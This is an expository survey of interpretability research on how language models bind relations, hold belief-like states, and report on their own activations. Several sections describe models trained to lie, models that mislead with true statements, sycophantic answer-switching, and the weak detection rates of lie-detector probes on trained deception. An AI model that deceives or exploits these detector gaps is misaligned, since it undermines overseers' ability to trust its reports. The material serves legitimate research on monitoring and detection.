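In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how models keep track of relations. They gave 11 open models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relations that the prompts implied but didn't state. The 14 kinds of problem included family relations, biological interactions and comparisons of age. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually inferred the right answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

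They then ran the models on a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", and copied the activations for the first "Eve" over those for the first "Beth". If models store a relation as an attribute of a person, these activations should encode that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead, the models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the clause about Carol still named Beth as her mother. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which suggests that the models represent that place separately from the name of the person in it.

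Qin and colleagues also tested whether the activation for a person is simply the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the place:

a(name, place) ≈ φ(name) + φ(place)

If a model's activation for a name is the sum of one vector for the name and another for its place in the prompt, subtracting the activations for the same name in two different places cancels the name and leaves the difference between the places. Researchers calculated this difference using one set of names. Then, in a prompt with different names, they added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most cases, the models answered as if the two people had swapped places.

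Addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each word. In the earlier example, adding names to roles gives (2, 3) for John as lover and (4, 0) for Mary as loved. With the roles swapped, John's activation is (2, 1) and Mary's is (4, 2). The separate activations show who loves whom, but both pairs add up to (6, 3), so a model that packs a whole sentence into one activation needs a stronger way to combine names and roles than addition.

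Another experiment tested when models combine relations. A model could work out how Carol is related to Alice as it reads, or it could store the two links and combine them when asked. Qin and colleagues used a second prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth" and continued as before, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for this prompt's second clause into the original prompt. The models generally still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so they were combining stored links. In some conditions, mostly involving families, the answers shifted towards those of the second prompt, for unclear reasons.

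Attention components find information using keys and retrieve it as values. Qin and colleagues found a small set of keys and values that leads from a name to a place, and another that leads from a place back to a name. When they planted a "false memory" by editing only the second set, the model's answers became inconsistent. It still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now identified Daisy as Beth's mother.

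### Replacing activations with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks use representations like Smolensky's. Smolensky himself is a member of the team. They chose a set of fillers and roles, then fitted an equation to a network's activations:

activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f and r are the filler and role vectors, W is a matrix that compresses their products, and b is a list of constants. They then replaced the network's activations with the values the equation gave and checked whether the rest of the network still produced the right output.

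The equation can easily fail this test. McCoy and colleagues trained four network designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. An equation that ignored letter order always did badly. One whose roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list averaged at least 97 per cent accuracy in every combination of task and design. More roles didn't guarantee a better fit, since a scheme with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, did worse than the positional scheme, which had 21.

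They then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they used roles suited to each task, replacing the model's activations for the problem at every layer lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, and the model then responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

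These results could still be compatible with a separate feature for every combination, such as "polite economists". McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some combinations when fitting the equation, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network represented each combination separately, the equation's accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations would be no better than chance, which is one in six when three letters are in unfamiliar positions. Its accuracy was well above chance for nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This is the study's best evidence against the kind of feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

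The researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves, and the tasks used narrow templates, so the study doesn't show that a model represents everything this way. A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses tensor products, because the equation includes other schemes as special cases. For example, if every filler and role vector includes a constant 1, the product of a filler and a role contains copies of both vectors, and W can add these together to reproduce the sums that Qin and colleagues found.

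### Whether networks have a language of thought

Both studies support the claim that handling structured problems requires structured representations. They also show that a network can learn such representations without engineers building them in, which the fourth step of the argument from systematicity seemed to rule out. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the network has learned to implement a symbol system. Qin and colleagues similarly describe their models as approximating a classical symbol-processing machine.

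McCoy and colleagues prefer a view they call limitivism, on which networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. Their most interesting evidence comes from full stops, where a model's activation has to summarise the preceding sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from this activation. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences exactly from the model's own activations and 96 per cent from the activations given by the equation. They conclude that the model has the structure but realises it imprecisely. However, the model's activations may also carry other information that interferes with the reconstruction, so the evidence that these structures are only approximate is weaker than the evidence that they exist.

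At the full stops, roles based on word order also fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This suggests that the representation there records the sentence's wording more than a thought about who did what. The family-tree experiments are better evidence of structured thought, because Eve's new place depended on her relations to other people, not just on where her name appeared. But a structured record of a prompt isn't necessarily a belief. The contradictory memory of Daisy and Beth doesn't count against a language of thought, since an ordinary database that stores mothers and daughters in separate tables could contain the same contradiction.

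A harder problem for the hypothesis is that structured representations don't guarantee systematic behaviour. In word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in training, it would have had no useful vector. McCoy and colleagues suggest that other networks may likewise develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in their training. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that when "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, networks often made mistakes when it was an object.

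The old choice was therefore poorly framed. A network can have symbolic structure, but its training still affects which roles it learns and which combinations it can handle. It may be roughly right to say that it solves a family-tree problem by implementing a symbol system, but to predict when it will fail, psychologists and interpreters have to study the network itself, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they could ignore.

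### What this means for reading features one at a time

A sparse autoencoder with features only for John, Mary and loving will give the same list of active features for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". It could instead learn a feature for each combination of name and role, but 1,000 names in 50 roles would then need 50,000 features, whereas separate features for names and roles would total only 1,050. The number of combinations isn't a serious problem for Othello-GPT, because 64 squares with three possible states make only 192.

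As with "French legal text", the autoencoder's penalty may favour a combined feature such as "John as lover" even when the model doesn't use one. An interpreter might then see two unrelated features for John, although the model uses a single vector for him and adds different roles to it.

This matters for monitoring because active features for "deceive", "user" and "developer" could mean that a user is trying to deceive a developer or the reverse. An interpreter can test a method on pairs of sentences that use the same words in different roles. If the method gives the same result for both sentences in a pair, it has lost the structure. She should also avoid averaging activations over a whole text. In the earlier example, both sentences average (3, 1.5), even though the activations for the individual words show who loves whom.

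Interventions may also need to cover more than one word. When McCoy and colleagues changed a filler in GPT-OSS, editing only the activations for that word worked almost as well as editing those for every affected word. When they changed a role, editing one word worked much less well, because information about structure is spread across the activations for many words. A one-word edit that fails to change who did what is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the relation.

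## When a representation amounts to a belief or a goal

Suppose an interpreter studies a model that screens loan applications. She finds a state that represents a complete proposition, namely that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group. She still doesn't know what the model does with this proposition. The model may just be well informed if it believes the proposition, but it will discriminate if it has the proposition as a goal.

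Philosophers call such stances towards a proposition propositional attitudes. Besides belief and desire, they include intention, supposition and credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses a similar loan example to argue that researchers should look for a model's attitudes as well as its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may represent an instruction to kill humans or a ban on killing them. Solving the binding problem would show how the concepts fit together, but not whether the model believes the resulting proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

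Interpreters can sometimes tell a belief from a goal by intervening on the representation. Suppose a model that controls a household robot has a state representing that the kitchen door is open. Switching that state on while the door is shut should make the robot try to walk through if the state is a belief, and open the door if it is a goal. The test works only if the interpreter knows something about the robot's other attitudes, because a robot with no reason to enter the kitchen might not react to the belief. Chalmers thinks the meanings of "belief" and "desire" probably include the principle that a system does what it believes will bring about what it desires. Interpreters therefore have to work out beliefs and goals together.

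### Thought logs

Chalmers's long-term challenge to the field is to build a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. His simplest example is a model playing chess:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Winning the game |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Moving the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

The log explains the move in a way that a list of active features for "queen" and "winning" would not. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every proposition q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, which a network encodes in its activations. The weights encode the inactive ones, such as a standing belief about the capital of France. A fuller log would also list the model's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

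Current methods fall well short of this. Causal tracing comes closest to locating a stored belief. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is and disrupted the activations for the tower's name. They restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the answer "Paris". The results pointed to a middle layer, and editing that layer made the model place the tower in Rome and recommend flying there to see it. But when a prompt asked for the name of a tower in Rome, the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower, whereas someone who believed it was there would have. Causal tracing also requires the researcher to choose each fact in advance.

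Probes have the same limitation, because someone must first label examples as true or false. Feng and colleagues reduced this labelling in 2024 by combining probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes output propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only in a small domain that the researchers have mapped out. There is also no obvious way to find goals using probes for facts.

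Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of propositions. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time, so recording the active ones would give a rough log of concepts. But no autoencoder could have a feature for every proposition. Feature labels can also be ambiguous about attitudes. A feature that fires when the model flatters a user might represent the concept of sycophancy, represent a goal of being sycophantic, or just accompany the behaviour, since people can flatter others without having the concept. Written chains of thought consist of sentences and often state goals, but they can omit or misrepresent what led to the answer.

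### Objections to looking for attitudes

Chalmers proposes that researchers study "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. This is his reply to the objection, which many people will raise, that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs or goals to log. In the generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. But ascribing goals to people is useful because the same goal guides them in many situations, which a thermostat's goal doesn't do. So an interpreter who logs a generalised goal still has to find out how wide a range of situations it guides the model in.

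In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory works like a small network they had trained, people have no beliefs as we normally understand them. The network judged whether each of 16 propositions was true. The whole network was involved in every answer, so no part of it stored any one proposition. We normally treat beliefs and desires as separate states. When we say that someone went to her office to see a colleague and not to collect her post, we assume that the two desires are separate and that only one of them caused the trip. The Eiffel Tower edit is some evidence that language models store facts more separately than the small network did, though its failure in the other direction suggests that the separation is incomplete.

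### The search for a truth direction

Researchers have run more experiments on belief than on any other attitude. If a model internally marks statements as true or false, a probe might detect those marks even when the model's answers are dishonest. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave a language model true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals, one at a time, and stored an activation for each. They trained a small nonlinear network to predict from the activations which statements were true. The network was highly accurate, even on topics they had left out of its training.

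Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needed no labels. They paired each statement with its opposite and trained a probe to give probabilities *p* and *q* to the two, using the loss

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly. The loss can't show which of the two groups of statements is true, since a probe that swapped every *p* and *q* would have the same loss.

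In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". On one set of common facts, adding negations reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to their summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

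They also argued that better data might not be enough. Researchers can only label settled facts, which are also widely accepted and easy to check online, so a probe might learn one of those properties instead of truth. Burns's method has a similar weakness. Most people accept "Paris is in France" and reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion can reach zero loss without tracking truth.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded later in 2023 with simpler probes and simpler statements, some of them negated. They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. It often worked on new topics and sentence structures. Shifting activations along it changed the model's judgements of whether statements were true. But the best directions for affirmative and negated statements differed.

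As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 if the city is in the country mentioned and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

| Sentence | Is the sentence true? | Is the city in the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
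| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

The two numbers are always equal for affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those sentences does not favor either number. A probe that relies on the second number will get every negated sentence wrong, and one that adds the two will give every negated sentence a score of zero.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed a pair of directions much like these. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the relative importance of the two directions changes from layer to layer. It measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences scored close to 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked the false statement higher in nearly every pair.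 The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers probably detect that "Paris" goes with "France" before the model has taken "not" into account.

Probes also generalise better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised to negated sentences on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Levinstein and Herrmann's result about negation therefore seems to have been partly due to the models of the time, but their argument that other properties can coincide with truth doesn't depend on the model.

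### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
2. Coherence: its verdicts are consistent with one another, including across logical combinations and rewordings.
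3. Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
4. Use: the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy belongs on the list because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. But reasonableness is much harder to test. A probe also needs a way to show when a model has no view. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore use a probe with classes besides true and false.

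If a probe gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.5, its readings are incoherent, because exactly one of the two must be true and so their probabilities must add up to 1. Someone with these credences would pay 80 pence for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true and 50 pence for one that returns £1 if it is false, spending £1.30 to get back £1 whatever happened. Burns's loss for this pair is 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.34. The incoherence might come from the probe rather than the model, but either way the readings can't be the model's credences.

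*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the separation between true and false statements inside models weakens after superficial changes to the text, even for models that usually answer correctly. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues placed other sentences before a statement. Relevant sentences moved the statement's position along the truth direction, as they should, but so did many irrelevant ones.

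The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts about cities failed on statements that required counting several cities. For simple facts, they also found almost unrelated directions when the model was asked whether a statement was correct and when it was just shown the statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical statements generally worked on the other four kinds. The probes scored only about 0.55 on "sycophantic lying", in which the model abandons its original answer for the one a user prefers. Training on all of these together produced directions that worked on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer therefore shows only that its training data didn't single out a general direction, not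 that none exists.

The general direction may track whether a statement is acceptable in its context, which is broader than whether the model believes it. It covers data in which the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor counts as true, and so do ethical examples that describe good behaviour.

The use criterion resembles Harding's, but it is harder to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth, but they would say different things. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it chose between right and wrong answers. On average, directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the general direction partly reflected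 sycophancy. Still, the general direction could be read most widely and did not help the model answer correctly, so researchers have yet to find a direction that clearly meets all four criteria.

### Belief as a pattern in what a system does

Researchers who search for a truth direction assume that a belief is something inside the model. Several philosophers reject this. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and then what it ought to do given them. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, any system that we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs, whatever its internal organisation.

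According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will say so if asked, go there when she wants milk and be surprised to find none. People sometimes have only some of the relevant dispositions, and Eric Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between believing". Chalmers suggests applying the idea to models whose answer to a question depends on its wording.

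Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a stranger believes and means, starting with no knowledge of their mind. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could do this from behaviour alone. His answer relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion is a form of this principle. In David Lewis's 1974 version, the interpreter is given every physical fact about the person, so a model's activations could serve as evidence on his version but not on Davidson's.

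If any of these views is right, a model could have beliefs even if no probe ever finds a truth direction. These views also suggest looking for beliefs in a model's answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) questions a model in several ways and treats consistent answers as evidence of what it believes. Larger models passed its consistency checks more often.

The usual objection to the intentional stance is that the wrong kind of process can produce the right behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies. Many people think this machine would believe nothing, even though it would talk like a believer. A defender of the intentional stance can answer that no such machine could exist, because there are too many possible conversations to store. That reply is convincing for conversations in general, but less so for a narrow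 behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, because the model could feasibly memorise the responses.

Role-play is a more serious problem for language models. A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat and draw the appropriate conclusions. An interpreter who saw only that conversation would ascribe a belief that the model might contradict in the next one. She has to decide whether the dispositions belong to the model or the character. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine a model's internals because its behaviour offers so little evidence, and because economists usually elicit beliefs by paying people for accurate forecasts, which gives a model no incentive. But they were writing about models that only produced text. Agents that use tools over many steps give an interpreter much more behavioural evidence.

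To assess whether ChatGPT has a mind, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether it has internal representations and stable dispositions to act. It needs both to have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that language models have internal representations according to informational, causal, structural and teleological theories. They find some evidence of dispositions to act in how models play strategic games, but they consider it inconclusive. Some sceptics argue that models can't have beliefs because training rewards them only for predicting words. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, but people still track the truth about many things because it helped them do that.

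### Lying and deceiving

Whether models have beliefs and intentions matters most when people claim that models lie. Lying requires asserting something one believes to be false, and many philosophers add that the speaker must intend to deceive. Deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Either can happen without the other. A pupil who denies cheating when everyone saw him do it lies but deceives no one, while a politician whose trial starts tomorrow may deceive people by truthfully saying that no one has convicted her.

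Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Even a perfect truth probe would then have no false statement to flag.

Researchers often define lying without reference to intention. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The second definition makes lies easy to label, but it infers what the model believes from whether it otherwise answers correctly.

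The substitution can go wrong. Ying and colleagues told their model that a user had expertise in the subject, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a certain answer. If the model switched to that answer, they labelled the reply a sycophantic lie. But a person might sincerely change her mind after hearing an expert's view. If the model did the same, its reply was not a lie, and the probes were right not to detect one.

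Training can also make it unclear whether a model believes what it says. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may be lying while still believing that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

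Researchers trained 13 models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. One reasons that the user is a woman but, when asked, claims not to know the user's gender. To test whether such models had learned more than a fixed response, the researchers gave them new tasks for which the belief was relevant. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" needs "allée" rather than "allé" if the speaker is a woman. In 78 per cent of new cases, models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had learned. This is good evidence of belief on a dispositional view, because the same assumption guides behaviour that the training didn't cover.

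Three detectors worked well when a prompt told models to lie but did much worse on these trained models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations for the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
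| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A second model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the lying models because their reasoning revealed what they believed. They acknowledge that this is circular, because researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they can already detect its belief. The test therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

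A probe also has to improve on simpler methods. Anthropic reported in 2025 that just asking models to classify their own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for its best technique.

### What a detector can show without beliefs or intentions

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, even if it responds only to something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that the model doesn't believe it has a certain harmful goal. They consider the strong hope far from achievable.

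Lies are probably rare in ordinary use, which makes even good detectors hard to rely on. One well-known detector is a probe whose developers reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how its threshold was set and found that it caught 73 per cent. If 100 of a model's 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with those corrected rates would flag 73 lies and 99 honest answers, so most of its alarms would be false.

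A detector can provide useful evidence even if a model has neither beliefs nor intentions. Suppose a model gives 1936 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, while an internal state that usually leads it to output "1937" is active. Detecting this conflict shows that the answer is suspect and that the model had better information available. An engineer can then correct the answer or look for whatever overrode the state, without deciding whether the model believed anything.

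The detector wouldn't show that the model lied, so it wouldn't support the predictions we make about liars. Someone who lies to protect a plan will probably invent new lies when the questions change, and carry out the plan when no one is watching. A model trained to give a false answer by reflex may give it only in situations like those in its training. If the detector doesn't fire, that proves little either way, since the model might be sincerely wrong, mislead with true statements, or encode the relevant information along a direction the probe doesn't measure.

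A truth probe doesn't detect goals, so evidence of intention has to come from elsewhere. An interpreter could test for intention by varying what the user already knows. If a model misleads users in order to give them a false belief, it should have less reason to do so when the conversation makes clear that they know the truth. If it makes the same misleading statement anyway, a reflex becomes a more likely explanation.

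## Reading representations out in words

A probe outputs a number and a sparse autoencoder outputs a list of active features, so an interpreter still has to put the result into words. The thought log that Chalmers proposed would instead consist of sentences about a model's attitudes. Two direct ways to get such sentences are to ask the model about its own states and to train a second system to translate activations into text.

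Both methods produce fluent sentences whether or not the sentences are true. Suppose a model is partway through a story, and one of its activations represents volcanoes. If the model outputs "I am thinking about volcanoes," the sentence is accurate, but the model could have produced it from the story's text alone. The sentence reports the activation only if it depends on the activation, so that if the activation had represented glaciers, the sentence should have been about glaciers.

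### Privileged access and inference about oneself

People learn about their own minds in at least two ways. Someone who is thinking about dogs can usually say so without observing her behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, because nobody else can find out in the same way. But if she notices she has been short with a colleague all morning and concludes that she must be annoyed with him, she is relying on evidence a friend could have used just as well.

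Models have plenty of material for the second method, because their training data describes both language models and human introspection. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) controls for this with a test that grew out of Robert Long's proposals. The test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with predictions of the same behaviour by a second model, trained on the first model's outputs. Suppose the first model predicts its own behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time and the second does so 60 per cent of the time. If the second model has learned everything an outsider could, the extra ten points must come from something only the first model has. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model could.

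Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that such an advantage may come from differences between the two models, since a second model with different training data might just imitate the first poorly. A fairer comparison would use a second model almost identical to the first.

Even if a model predicted its own choices better than an outsider could in a fair comparison, this would show little about what its internal states represent. A model that has to predict which of two bets it would choose can start working out its choice and answer accordingly. No outsider could use the model's own workings in this way, but the model hasn't described any of its internal states.

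### Injecting a concept

Researchers can test whether a self-description depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the description changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, in experiments first published in October 2025. He made a vector for a concept by recording a model's activations on a prompt that involved the concept and subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt. He then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream, as in steering. He also told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

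Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
2. Grounding: the description would change if the state did.
3. Internality: the state affects the description without passing through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and the description derives from this.

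The third criterion excludes a model that writes three sentences about volcanoes, reads them back and concludes that it is thinking about volcanoes. The fourth excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" only because an injection has made that word more likely. Its answer is true, but it didn't recognise anything about itself before it produced the word. Asking the model whether it notices a thought helps rule this out, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely.

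At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected any text it could have inferred this from. It also said the thought stood out unnaturally, though Lindsey warns that this detail may be an embellishment.

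In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected a vector for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. He also has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, which matters most for telling whether the model is reporting a state or just being influenced by it.

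### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Noticing an injected concept and naming it could have different causes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They argue that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without access to what it was. On this view, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection has made that word more likely.

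At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The results are therefore compatible with actual false-alarm rates of up to about 10 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

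The wrong guesses are the most striking evidence, because they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept was injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, they should have guessed words such as "snow" or "mountain" when "avalanches" was injected.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. When they put the concept's name into one of Qwen's earlier replies, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

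These results are good evidence that detection and naming are partly separate, but weaker evidence that the models never have access to the content. A model might have access on some trials and guess "apple" on the others. If access were all or nothing on each trial, though, we would expect correct names to appear as early as wrong ones, and they don't.

The evidence for detection is also weaker than the rates suggest. At one layer and injection strength where Qwen seemed to introspect well, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect. At many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model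 as in itself.

Some evidence supports the other side. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) stopped an injection early and found that the information a model stores for its attention components still distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald fairly reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, since the result doesn't show that the model used the information to answer a question about itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and detection was strongest when models answered in their trained assistant persona. This strengthens the case for detection but doesn't show that the models have access to content.

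Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections, and models may know about their own habits in another way. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models could then describe this tendency. A later study found that a content-specific vector could account for such descriptions. For injected concepts, an interpreter can reasonably treat "I notice something unusual" as weak evidence of a disturbance, but should treat the concept the model names as a guess until another method confirms it.

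### Translating activations with a second model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate activations from three Claude models into text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description plays the same role as the list of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

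Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original activation. If *a* is the activation, *â* its reconstruction and *ā* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

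The score doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in a set of activations depends on a text's topic and 10 per cent on which king it mentions. A description that gives only the topic can score 0.9. If the description also names a king at random and the reconstructor relies on the name, the score falls to 0.8, because the reconstruction misses the right king's contribution and adds a wrong one. But if the names are usually wrong, the reconstructor will learn to ignore them, and the score will return to 0.9 whichever king the description names. Training then no longer discourages the false detail.

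A description of a text about Korean historical records might correctly give the topic but name a source that the text never mentions. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

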